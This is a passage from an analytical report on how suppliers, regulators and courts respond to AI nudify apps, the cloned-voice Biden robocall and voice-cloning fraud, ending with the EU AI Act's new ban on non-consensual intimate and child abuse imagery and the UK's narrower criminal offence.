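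The requests are not findings that anyone broke the law. They went to companies that the evidence on app stores and search points to, but not to YouTube and X, which sent the most social media visits to the ten busiest sites. In the UK, the Online Safety Act's duties largely do not apply to app stores. In the US, a coalition of 55 civil society groups called on state attorneys general in May 2026 to take legal action against Apple and Google, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that joined the coalition.

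### Hosting, sign-in and payment

Nudify websites also use other companies' hosting, sign-in and payment services. *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, a July 2025 investigation by Lakatos with Alexios Mantzarlis of Indicator, examined 85 such sites. Based on their source code, 62 appeared to rely on Amazon or Cloudflare to host or deliver their pages. Customers could sign in with a Google account on 53. Some sites took card payments through companies such as PayPal and Coinbase, either directly or through an intermediary.

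In March 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that 104 of the 181 nudify sites it surveyed used Cloudflare and 28 used Vercel, another hosting company. The two surveys covered different sites, so comparing them can't establish a trend, but nudify sites clearly still depended on large suppliers after the publicity. The institute has no evidence that these companies knew what their customers were selling. It suggests that a few of them could disrupt much of the market, but only if they acted together, because an operator can quickly rebuild its site with another supplier.

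Payment companies are harder to identify from outside. The institute found Square's name or code on 39 sites, Stripe's on 25 and PayPal's on 20, but did not confirm that any of these companies served the sites' operators. A site may display a payment company's logo only to reassure customers. On some sites, a "pay by card" option led to an intermediary that settled in cryptocurrency, which makes it harder for a card company to recognise the merchant.

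Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) documented an earlier case of disguised payments. It traced them through four sites with separate domains and nearly identical designs, three of which named the same company as copyright holder.

Most of the nudify bots on the messaging service Telegram, and at least four of the 28 websites the institute studied closely, accept Telegram's virtual currency. People can buy that currency through Apple's and Google's app stores, so the stores may also take payments that end up with services they would refuse to list.

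Cutting off card payments should deter casual customers more than committed ones. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) compared 282,154 comments on 4chan with 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit from the second half of 2025. They found links to 54 commercial nudify apps on Reddit, while 4chan users mostly exchanged open models, instructions and adapters, including 156 adapters of 141 female celebrities. The sexual model mentioned most on 4chan came up 1,049 times there and 18 times on Reddit.

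People who run a model on their own computers don't need a payment company, and some casual customers may learn to do the same. Medeiros and colleagues found that 56% of the cases in which someone on the forums went on to create images were linked to users who taught others. But learning takes more effort than entering a card number, so some people will presumably give up.

### What happened after sites closed

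San Francisco's City Attorney has sued the operators of undressing websites directly, and had done so by the time Meta filed its own lawsuit, according to Fast Feed's *Meta cracks down on nudify apps after being exposed*. Total traffic to the ten leading sites in Indicator's data still grew in the six months to October 2025, but that total doesn't show whether the sites the city sued lost visitors or reopened under other names.

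A court, unlike a supplier, can order an operator to stop and pay penalties, but such orders are hard to enforce when the owners are hidden or the company is foreign. Customers of an app that closes may also move to its competitors. An earlier study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that suspected automated advertisements on X often used the names of popular apps that no longer existed to attract people searching for them.

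The best evidence on displacement is the closure of the largest deepfake pornography site on 5 May 2025. The site said that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn. It mainly distributed finished material and did not sell an undressing tool. At the end of the year, Indicator still counted the closure as notable progress.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, followed three other forums for 48 weeks to see whether activity there fell or rose after the site closed. The US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images, a week before the closure, so they treated the two events as one. For each forum section devoted to synthetic sexual images, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of the same forum's other pornographic sections chosen to match that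 section's activity before the events.

Activity rose on all three forums and was still elevated when the study ended in September. The deepfake section of one forum averaged 737 more posts a week than its comparison, the AI section of another averaged 103 more, and 4chan's board for adult requests averaged 3,294 more. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board and classed 86% as requests for synthetic sexual images of real people.

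These increases are too large to have come entirely from the closed site's former users. The site had 48,734 posts in total, or roughly 130 a week averaged over its seven years. The first forum's gain was more than five times that weekly average. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro describe net growth as well as displacement.

The study provides weaker evidence about what caused the growth. Activity on the first forum began to rise in March, before either event, and 4chan was offline for much of late April. Better image generators could also have made the AI sections grow faster than ordinary pornography, whatever happened to the site. The figures do show that one supplier can close a major site for months, and that the closure was not enough to reduce activity on the remaining forums.

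### Should payment and infrastructure companies decide?

The main objection to relying on suppliers is that they can remove lawful material without a hearing. Like Civitai, another model host gave way to payment processors and restricted everything related to pornography or real celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. The article calls the processors "the ultimate arbiter" of what people can easily put online. Such a broad restriction covers erotica about invented adults as well as abuse.

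The May 2025 closure raises the same concern. Few people would defend the site, but its announcement did not say which supplier had withdrawn or why. A company that can withdraw service from an abusive site can also withdraw it from a lawful one, whose owner may have nowhere to appeal.

This objection is weak for an app that advertises undressing women. A supplier can read the offer on the home page, and the lawful use, by adults altering pictures of themselves, is small. The objection is much stronger for face-swap apps and photo editors, which many people use harmlessly. Its strength also depends on what the supplier normally sees. An app store reviews each app and takes a share of its revenue, so the store can reasonably be responsible for testing the app. A card network or a company that delivers web pages serves a vast range of businesses and usually sees neither the photograph nor the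 result.

A warning and a chance to fix the problem would meet part of the objection. One virtual dressing-room app detected nudity in the Tech Transparency Project's test and blurred the picture, but let the tester remove the blur. After the group contacted the app's Polish developer, he released an Android version with stronger filters before the report came out. Payment and hosting companies could tell a general-purpose app which rule it had broken, show the evidence and allow an appeal. An operator that openly sells undressing would only use the extra time to move to another provider, so cutting off those apps immediately is easier to justify.

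## The cloned Biden robocall: voice tools and telephone carriers

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters in the state received a recorded phone call. A voice like President Joe Biden's complained of "a bunch of malarkey" from Republicans and asked Democrats to "save your vote for the November election". Nudify apps advertise their purpose, but this recording had no such obvious sign of misuse. It contained no nudity, and an impressionist could have performed the same words as satire. It was harmful because listeners might believe that Biden was speaking and that voting in January would stop them from voting in November.

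### From a script to 9,581 calls

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone companies, reconstructed the scheme from emails, texts, payment records and an interview with its organiser, a political consultant named Steve Kramer. According to its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer approached Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers, on the Friday before the calls. At 8:57 on Saturday morning he emailed a script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans magician who knew how to use AI tools. The magician made two versions of the recording with ElevenLabs, a commercial voice-cloning service, and sent them back 76 minutes later. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

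Kramer gave Voice Broadcasting the recording, a list of likely Democratic voters and a phone number to display as the caller's. The number belonged to a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was leading a campaign to write in Biden's name on the ballot. Voice Broadcasting used the equipment of Life Corporation, a company under the same ownership, and Life passed many of the calls to a carrier, Lingo Telecom. The companies had placed 9,581 calls by 7:12 on Sunday evening, about an hour after they started.

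ElevenLabs could have recognised Biden's voice before it produced any audio. It had much less reason to suspect the script, which could have been for a parody or a training exercise, and it did not have the list of voters or the false number. ElevenLabs reportedly suspended the account after the calls, so the suspension could only prevent further recordings.

Voice Broadcasting had the best evidence before the first call went out, because it held the recording, the voter list, the schedule and the number to be displayed. With Kramer's permission, it added a sentence to the end of the message telling people to call that number if they wanted no more calls. Kramer says the company knew nothing of his plan, but if anyone there had called the number before the message went out, the former party chair would have exposed the plan.

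The former chair got the first call from a confused voter at about 6:17 and dismissed it. Ten more had come by about eight o'clock, but by then Voice Broadcasting had finished making the robocalls. Even an immediate complaint would have left a carrier less than an hour to act, so any useful check had to happen before the robocalls went out.

### What Lingo vouched for

US carriers have had to authenticate calls on their internet-based networks since June 2021, under a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The first carrier to handle a call attaches a digital signature that shows how much the carrier knows about the caller. The FCC's *Order* (2024) on Lingo describes three levels. "A" means the carrier can identify its customer and has verified the customer's link to the displayed number. "B" means it can identify the customer but has not verified that link. "C" means it has no relationship with whoever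 started the call.

Lingo signed 3,978 of the New Hampshire calls with an "A" without checking the number itself. It relied on Life's written assurance that Life would identify its own customers and verify their numbers, its earlier research into Life, and Life's 16-year record as a customer. The FCC had already warned both companies about apparently illegal robocalls, according to an announcement carried by Telecompetitor. When it proposed a fine, the FCC argued that the false rating had made the calls less likely to be blocked or flagged. Given what Lingo said it knew, a "B" would probably have been accurate, though it would not necessarily have stopped the calls.

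Lingo could have met this duty without listening to the message or deciding whether the voice was synthetic. It would have broken the same rule if Kramer had hired an impressionist or read the script in his own voice. This made the case easier to prove than one about the content of the recording, and it meant the carrier did not have to judge political speech.

Lingo's best defence was that the FCC had never said how thoroughly a carrier must check. Nathan Simington, then an FCC commissioner, backed the proposed fine but wrote that Lingo had probably met industry standards (*Statement of Commissioner Nathan Simington*, 2024). He called the action "back-door rulemaking" and urged the FCC to set clear rules at once. He had a point, since carriers could not have known in advance that the FCC would consider a one-page form from a customer inadequate.

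In August 2024 Lingo settled for $1 million, half the proposed fine. It also agreed to give an "A" only to numbers it had itself assigned to the caller, to collect business records from customers who buy the kind of connection Life used, and to refuse payment in cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency.

The FCC took longer to consider the general rules Simington wanted. In April 2026, almost two years after his statement, its *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asked whether carriers should have to obtain every new or renewing customer's name, physical address, government-issued identification number and second phone number. High-volume callers would also have to state the purpose of their calls. The FCC proposed per-call penalties and declined to let a carrier rely on another company's identity checks, which is close to what Lingo did with Life. In May it also proposed stricter standards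 for signatures.

Identity checks burden people who never make a robocall. The FCC asked about privacy, the burden on small carriers, and customers who buy prepaid phones in shops. A prepaid phone can matter a great deal to someone hiding from a violent partner, so requirements that increase with call volume seem easier to justify than one standard for everybody.

Carriers must also help investigators trace illegal calls, and the FCC can disconnect those that do not. In November 2026, it barred eight providers from US networks for ignoring traceback requests, which carriers must answer within 24 hours, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations*.

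### Fines, an acquittal and a default judgment

| Who | Proceeding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kramer | FCC, false caller ID | $6 million fine, September 2024 |
| Kramer | New Hampshire criminal trial | Acquitted on all charges, June 2025 |
| Kramer | Civil suit by voters and the League of Women Voters | $22,500 in damages and a nationwide injunction, November 2025 |
| Lingo | FCC, false "A" signatures | $1 million settlement, August 2024 |
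| Lingo | The same civil suit | Settled, March 2025 |
| Voice Broadcasting and Life | The same civil suit | Settled with a compliance plan, May 2025 |

The FCC fined Kramer for the false number, not for the cloned voice. It charged $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls it had verified, then doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. Kramer did not contest the fine and has refused to pay it, according to AP's *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*, from November 2025.

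Kramer may never have to pay the FCC's fine. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that an FCC fine does not bind anyone until the Justice Department wins a jury trial, at which the FCC's own findings have no effect. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the department has five years from the FCC's order to sue. In Kramer's case that period ends in September 2029.

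New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reported that Kramer admitted at his criminal trial to arranging the calls. He testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI. He also argued that the state's voter suppression law did not apply because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned the primary, making it a meaningless straw poll. The verdict does not show which argument persuaded the jury. The second argument has nothing to do with AI, so the acquittal is poor evidence that criminal law cannot be applied to a cloned voice.

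The acquittal did not block the civil suit, which relied on different laws and a lower standard of proof. The three voters who sued had all realised that the call was fake, and all voted. They could still win because the Voting Rights Act also covers attempts to intimidate or coerce voters, and because federal telephone law bans most recorded-voice calls to homes without the recipient's consent. The FCC confirmed eighteen days after the calls that this restriction covers AI-generated voices. The New Hampshire federal district court's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) calculated damages of $2,500 for each voter and tripled them because Kramer had acted knowingly.

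The League of Women Voters overstated the judgment's weight in calling it a "critical precedent", since Kramer never appeared and the court accepted the plaintiffs' factual claims as true. The court also assumed, without deciding, that private citizens may sue under the relevant part of the Voting Rights Act, a question on which US courts disagree. Kramer said he would not pay these damages either.

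The companies were easier to influence because they wanted to stay in business. Voice Broadcasting and Life acknowledged that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters" and promised to prevent such messages, according to the League of Women Voters' *Federal Court Approves a Consent Agreement To Protect Citizens*. ElevenLabs was not a defendant in the suit.

### How six voice-cloning products checked consent

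In March 2025 the nonprofit Consumer Reports tested products from six companies by trying to clone an employee's voice from existing audio. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concluded that four of the six, including ElevenLabs, did not take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. These four companies' products asked the tester only to tick a box, or make a similar declaration, confirming a legal right to the voice. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* adds that they had no technical way to check that the speaker had agreed.

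The other two products, from Descript and Resemble AI, had stronger safeguards, but neither was secure. Descript required a recorded consent statement, which Consumer Reports considered easy to get around, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Claburn reported for The Register that Descript was also among four companies that opened an account for anyone who gave a name and an email address. ElevenLabs did less than Descript to confirm the speaker's consent, but it was not among those four and was stricter about the customer's identity.

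The test shows what an ordinary customer could do in early 2025, more than a year after the Biden calls made the risk plain. It covered six products, any of which may have changed since, and it did not measure how often customers misused them.

### Consent phrases, blocked voices and records

A tick-box relies on the customer's word that the speaker has consented. With a consent phrase, the service shows a new sentence, records the speaker reading it aloud, and compares that recording with the sample to be cloned. A reliable version would have stopped the magician who cloned Biden's voice, since Biden was not available to read the sentence. It would also block clones made from a relative's online videos, the most common worry in family fraud. But it excludes some people with good reasons to clone a voice, such as a patient who has lost the ability to speak and wants to rebuild their voice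 from old recordings.

A service can instead keep a list of blocked voices and refuse any sample that closely matches one. This suits presidents and candidates, whose voices are easy to obtain and whose impersonation could affect an election. It does not protect a private person if the company has no recording of their voice. It can also block a comedian's lawful imitation, unless the service makes exceptions.

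Payment records help investigators find the customer and may deter people who want to stay anonymous, though they do not stop a first recording. In the New Hampshire case, a payment-app record connected the magician to Kramer's family. Kramer had told the magician that nobody could trace the call because the number was false. A stolen card or a paid intermediary, such as the magician, weakens this safeguard.

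Traceable outputs let someone who has only the recording identify the service that made it. Pindrop, a voice-security company, analysed the Biden message and identified ElevenLabs' software as its source. A service that keeps a log or fingerprint of what it generates can then find the account responsible. An audio watermark could make the match more certain if it survived the phone line. But tracing the recording does not help voters who have already stayed at home.

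As with image generators, these safeguards do not apply to anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. They should still deter customers like the magician, who made the recording in just over an hour with a commercial product.

### How much money cloned voices take

Estimates of fraud losses are much less reliable than their precise totals suggest. The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was the first with a section on AI. That section recorded 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. This is about 4% of all losses in the report. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* puts AI-linked investment fraud at $632 million, about 70% of the AI total, so calls from people posing as relatives account for less than half of the AI losses.

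The "distress scam", in which a caller pretends to be a relative in an emergency, is the fraud category closest to the familiar story of a grandchild's cloned voice. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* gives losses from these scams of just over $5 million, under 1% of all losses to AI-enabled fraud. Investment and romance scams may also use cloned voices, so total losses from voice cloning may be higher.

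The FBI says its figures for crimes involving AI could be too low. A victim has to report the crime and know, or guess, that AI was involved, which is hard to judge from a brief, frightening phone call. Some people may also wrongly blame AI for a human impostor, since criminals were posing as grandchildren long before voice cloning.

The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, reports a far larger loss of $3.5 billion to all imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 figure. That total includes scams with and without AI, so it does not measure losses from voice cloning alone. None of these figures can show whether safeguards at voice-cloning companies have reduced fraud.

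### Innocent scripts and suspicious patterns

A voice service can tell less from a request about whether the result will be harmful than an image app can. A request to undress a woman in an uploaded photograph already describes the harmful result, and the only missing fact is whether she agreed. A customer who submits the line "I've had an accident and I need money" to a voice service may be writing a radio play, recording a fraud-awareness course or planning a fraud. Blocking such lines would inconvenience the playwright and the course maker, while the fraudster could choose less suspicious wording. Confirming consent would not rule out fraud either, because a person can deceive others with a voice they have every right to use.

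Companies further along the chain from voice tool to listener often have better evidence of deception, and they don't need to know whether the voice is real. A carrier can see thousands of short calls from a customer with no proven right to the displayed number. A bank can see a pensioner sending her savings to an account she has never paid before, and an advertising platform can see dozens of new accounts promoting the same investment with the same celebrity. The FCC considers the first carrier to handle a call best placed to stop illegal calls because it can screen customers before they dial.

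Each of these companies also misses some fraud. A single call to a grandparent looks normal to a carrier, so the bank may be the only company with a chance to interrupt the fraud. A bank could not have helped in New Hampshire, because nobody asked the voters for money. Either a voice service that blocked Biden's voice or a calling company that verified the number could have stopped that scheme on its own, without having to work out what Kramer intended.

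## The EU ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent

Undressing tools are easier to regulate than voice services because the harm is plain from what the tool does, whereas a voice service can rarely tell from a script whether a caller means to deceive anyone. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans undressing tools directly. It added two bans to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists the AI practices that the EU prohibits outright. One covers systems that make intimate material of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026.

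A few months after the Grok scandal made undressing tools a political priority, lawmakers added the bans to a package meant mostly to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its duties. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that campaigns on automated systems, supported the change because the Digital Services Act and other existing rules mainly address how such pictures spread. The bans apply earlier, when a company offers the tool or someone uses it, even if nobody posts the result.

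### Which pictures and recordings count

The ban on non-consensual material covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity. Recital 12, part of the explanatory text before the law's binding articles, lists the intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area and anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. Material is realistic if the person's face, voice or body is credible, even if the setting is absurd. The ban would therefore cover a lifelike nude image of a real person on the moon, but not a cartoon of that person.

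This definition leaves out many of the pictures that caused the Grok scandal. Recital 12 excludes partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity, so the ban does not cover putting an adult stranger in a bikini. It also does not cover digitally removing a woman's hijab.

Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. It must also cover the particular picture or edit, so a woman who posts a swimsuit photograph has not agreed to a nude version of it. A company may still offer a tool for making intimate pictures of real people if it distributes the tool in a way that reliably collects and records the consent of the person shown. AlgorithmWatch had proposed requiring a consent request for any depiction of a real person, which would also have covered many harmless pictures.

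The ban does not cover an edit to an existing intimate picture if the edit exposes no more of the intimate parts and does not change the nature of any sexual activity. Photo editors can therefore brighten a nude portrait or change its background without checking consent. The exclusion is harder to apply to face swaps, which neither Article 5 nor its recitals mention. An app's operator could argue that putting a coworker's face on a pornographic video is excluded because it exposes no more of the body in the video. The better reading is that the app has created a new picture of the coworker naked, which the ban prohibits.

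The CSAM ban takes its definition from a 2011 EU directive. The ban has no consent test, has no exclusion for small edits and doesn't require an identifiable child. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from a network of 58 hotlines that take reports of such material, notes that generators can produce it without starting from a photograph of any child. The only exception is for people with a "without right" defence under national law, meaning they had lawful authority to act. Recital 13 gives the examples of police investigations and red teaming to check whether a system complies. Developers in countries that recognise the defence may therefore be able to test directly for CSAM instead of relying on harmless substitutes.

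### The test for providers and deployers

The first test for a provider, the company that places a system on the market or puts it into service, is whether the system is intended to make the banned material. If it is, the provider has broken the law and no further test applies.

A provider of a system with some other purpose breaks the law only if two conditions are met. First, the banned material must be a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training or features that users can get without significant technical modification. A single image that nobody can reproduce would presumably not meet this condition. Second, the system must lack reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent this outcome and correct misuse that the provider observes or that others report.

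Recital 12 gives examples of safeguards from every stage of a model's development and use: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, checking prompts and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse, and acting on complaints. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. This standard is more lenient than the one in the binding article, which requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the material. The difference matters because even careful filtering does not stop everything, as Friedrich and colleagues found.

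The AI Act calls anyone who uses a system under their own authority a "deployer". A deployer violates the ban only by using a system to deliberately make the banned material. An advertising agency that uses a badly filtered image service for shoe advertisements is not at fault, even if the service's provider is. A deployer who gets a nude picture by accident is not at fault either, but someone who bypasses a lawful service's filters to make one is at fault.

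The AI Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, an article for a Swedish digital-rights site, Alexandersson (2026) writes that using AI on a home computer to make an intimate image of someone without their consent directly violates the new ban. That is doubtful if a man makes a fake nude of a coworker for his own gratification, since the definition appears to exclude him. National law then determines whether he has committed a crime. Alexandersson also expects national law to deal with most private users, in Sweden through offences such as unlawful breach of privacy and defamation.

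### Five actors under the test

| Actor | Position under Article 5 | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built undressing app | Banned | Its intended purpose |
| General image service with weak filters | Banned if users can repeatedly get such pictures | Whether its safeguards are adequate |
| Developer releasing an open-weight model | Unsettled | Whether the release is a system or only a model |
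| Author of an explicit adapter | Unsettled for the file alone | The same, and whether sharing it is commercial |
| Model host | Probably not covered for storing other people's files | Whether it offers a system of its own |

The ban applies most clearly to apps built to undress people in photographs. Under the AI Act, a company's advertising is evidence of a system's intended purpose, so an operator that promises its app can undress anyone has shown what the app is for. Vaguer advertising would do little to help the operator avoid the ban, since the output is foreseeable and such apps have no safeguards. Asking users to tick a box confirming that the person in the photograph agrees should not help either, because it does not reliably show that person's consent.

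Whether the ban covers a general image service depends largely on how easily an ordinary user can get the banned output. Most of the Hugging Face image editors that AI Forensics tested undressed an artificial woman after one plain request. The same result with a real woman's photograph would be strong evidence that the output is reproducible and needs no technical modification. A filter that looks only for particular words, like some of those xAI used, would probably be inadequate, because the European Union regulation requires providers to allow for foreseeable ways around their safeguards. Providers must also correct misuse after launch, so a company that took as long as xAI did to restrict a tool it knew people were misusing would have to explain why the delay was reasonable.

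### When is a model a system?

Article 5 prohibits AI systems and doesn't mention models. According to *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, the Act treats a general-purpose model as a building block that becomes a system only when someone combines it with other components, such as a user interface. The Act's article on scope, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also lists systems and general-purpose models separately. On this reading, a developer that publishes only a model's weights has not placed a banned system on the market, even if the model can easily make nudes of real people.

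There are good arguments against that reading. Article 5 refers to a system's training and architecture, which are the model developer's work. Under Recital 12, corrective measures should take account of how the provider releases the system, for example as open source, so lawmakers expected the ban to cover some open releases. The AI Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not apply to practices banned under Article 5. Many developers also publish code for running the model, and some add a demonstration page, which may be enough to make the release a system. A developer could then reduce its legal risk, without making anyone safer, by publishing the weights with less software.

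If an open release counts as a system, the next dispute will be over "significant technical modification". Switching off the removable filter on the first Stable Diffusion took very little effort, and a court could easily find that this was not significant. Retraining a model on thousands of explicit pictures is probably significant. Adding an adapter that someone else made falls in between, because the user does almost nothing but the adapter's author may have done a lot of work. If courts ignore the author's work, the developer becomes responsible for what other people add to its model.

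The developer also has to meet the standard for safeguards. No available technique reliably stops people from retraining an image model, so a developer could match the state of the art and still be unable to show that its measures reduced misuse enough. But under Recital 12, the measures need only be reasonable for the specific system, and the ban should not stop providers from developing technical capabilities. A court could use these passages to allow a carefully filtered open model, but it would have more trouble excusing a developer that did no filtering or testing.

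Someone who makes an adapter for undressing people has the clearest bad intent of the three, yet the ban may not cover the file. Alexandersson writes that this person becomes the provider of a banned system and that uploading the file is illegal, but says in the same article that it is not self-evident that the ban covers the distribution of weights. The more cautious statement fits the law better, because an adapter does nothing until someone combines it with a model and the software to run it. The AI Act also treats supply as placing on the market only when it is part of a commercial activity, whether paid or free, so a hobbyist who shares a file might escape the ban on that ground too. Someone who puts the adapter, a model and an upload button together on a web page has built a system with an obvious purpose.

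Model hosts are the least exposed to the ban. Article 5 applies to whoever places a system on the market, puts it into service or uses it, and a host that stores other people's files does not normally do any of these. When a host runs someone else's tool on its own computers, as Hugging Face does with Spaces, the tool's author appears to be the provider, although the host supplies the computing power. The host would become a provider if it offered an image editor under its own name. Alexandersson expects the Digital Services Act's rules on illegal content to affect hosts, but does not predict how many models and adapters they will remove as a result.

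The European Commission published draft guidelines on the two bans on the day the bans took effect, and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. The draft supplements 2025 guidelines on the older prohibitions in Article 5. The Commission describes the 2025 guidelines as non-binding and says only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Developers can therefore use the new guidelines to learn how the Commission intends to read the word "system", but a court could later disagree.

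### Who enforces the bans

National authorities share enforcement with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most widely used AI models. The AI Office alone is responsible for systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. With some exceptions, it is also solely responsible for systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group makes both.

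Both rules matter for Grok. The version inside X comes under the AI Office because it is part of a very large platform. The standalone app would also come under the AI Office if xAI's model counts as general-purpose, because the same group makes the model and the app. A group cannot avoid this by assigning the model to one company and the app to another. Vergnolle raised a concern about this kind of split in relation to X's risk reports under the Digital Services Act.

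Most nudify websites run on an open model from an unrelated developer, so national authorities are responsible for enforcing the ban against them. This division of enforcement makes sense for large companies, which would otherwise face investigations in many countries at once. But it leaves national authorities to pursue the most clearly illegal services, whose owners are often abroad and often the hardest to find.

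The AI Office can demand information and access to a system, inspect premises, order a company to keep its records, and have a system withdrawn from the market. It can also accept a company's promises and make them binding. A company that ignores the Office's orders faces daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act against a system the Office supervises, the Office must say within four months whether it will.

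For a system inside a very large platform, investigators first examine the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires. They may use information gathered under either that law or the AI Act to enforce the other only if the company agrees, so the Commission needs that agreement before it can use its existing file on Grok and X in an AI Act case. The detailed rules for AI Office proceedings were still a draft in November, when the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) appeared.

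According to the European Commission, individuals and organisations can complain to the competent authority or go directly to court, and there is an online complaint form for systems that the AI Office supervises.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). An undressing service with yearly revenue of €5 million would therefore face a fine of at most €350,000. An operator might treat that as a business cost, so an order to shut the service down matters more than the fine.

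### The UK's narrower offence

The UK chose criminal law. In January 2026 its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, announced that the Crime and Policing Bill would make it an offence to supply tools designed to create non-consensual intimate images. The bill already contained an offence covering AI tools made or adapted to produce CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

An offence that depends on what a tool is designed for corresponds to the EU's test of intended purpose, but it has no equivalent of the EU's rule on foreseeable output. A general image service with poor filters would therefore fall outside the offence and face action only under other laws, such as the Online Safety Act, which did not let Ofcom investigate how the standalone Grok app made its pictures. However, "tool" is broader than "AI system". It more naturally covers an adapter trained to undress people,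 and a prosecutor would not first have to prove that the adapter was a complete product.

The two approaches also put pressure on different people. The threat of prison may deter someone in Britain who builds or sells such a tool, even if their company has no assets and a fine on it would mean little to them. But prosecutors must identify a person and prove the case beyond reasonable doubt. That standard suits deliberate abuse, but it would be poorly suited to judging whether a large company's filters were good enough.

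### Vague wording and cautious companies

Several key terms in the EU test have no fixed meaning, including "reasonable", "adequate", "reliably" and "significant". The main argument for this wording is that a fixed list of filters would soon be out of date and would not suit some systems. An open-weight developer and a chatbot company cannot use the same controls, and a rule that named today's best detector would still protect a company using it in five years, even if it were outdated by then.

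That defence works fairly well for companies that run their own services. They can test a tool with artificial photographs, see how often it fails and fix it. An open-weight developer cannot recall copies of its model, so it has to judge the law correctly before release, and it has to do so now, while the guidelines are still a draft. Simington raised a similar objection to the FCC's proposed fine for Lingo.

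Alexandersson's main worry is over-blocking. A tool can hardly detect whether the person in a photograph has consented, so a company threatened with a huge fine will prefer to refuse too many requests. Alexandersson also fears that lawmakers will later use the same technical controls against other kinds of content, and finds it remarkable that the EU now regulates what a technology can create as well as what people may spread.

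According to Recital 14, the bans are a justified and narrow limit on free expression. The ban on intimate material covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented, and providers of general tools need only have reasonable safeguards. Recital 12 also protects artistic nudes that do not realistically depict identifiable people, virtual fitting rooms, and medical images.

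The ban leaves consensual nudity lawful, but the regulation does not oblige image services to accept it. Refusing all nudity is cheaper and less risky than verifying consent, so an adult who wants to make AI nudes of herself will probably need a specialised service, if anyone finds it profitable to run one. Whether controls will spread to other content is harder to assess. Commercial image services already had the technical means, having filtered prompts and outputs for several kinds of content long before the ban, but extending the ban to new subjects would still need new legislation.

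### Operators outside the EU

The AI Act applies to any provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever it is based. Alexandersson doubts that developers around the world will comply, and warns that users may turn to less restricted models from anonymous developers abroad, which could bring new risks.

*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) also argues that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often offshore. The researchers searched 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked pictures and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, or about one in six of the Parliament's women. Eight of the 50, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual pictures that were still online. For others, the researchers found only a search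 result with the member's name, which might lead to deleted material or to none at all.

Shultz and colleagues also found a kind of site that the ban may miss. For 22 members, a "gateway" page displayed the politician's biography or official portrait next to a link to an undressing tool. The page encourages abuse of a particular person but generates no images itself, so its owner is not clearly the provider or deployer of an AI system. The researchers want the ban to cover these pages and the misuse of open-weight models. They also want app stores, payment companies, hosts and domain registrars to have a duty to check their customers and to be liable if they fail to prevent abuse, an idea they take from British law.

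The ban should still have some effect on operators whom no EU authority can find, because it makes their product illegal throughout the EU. A supplier that learns what such a customer sells can no longer treat serving them as a question of taste. In its first-day requests to app stores, Google Search and Meta, the Commission already refers to illegal apps. Search engines may be the hardest to clean up. Shultz and colleagues found that results linking 26 members to such sites stayed in the search index after the sites' domains had gone, some of them seized by authorities.

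## Marking rules in the EU, California and China: can a label travel from generator to viewer?

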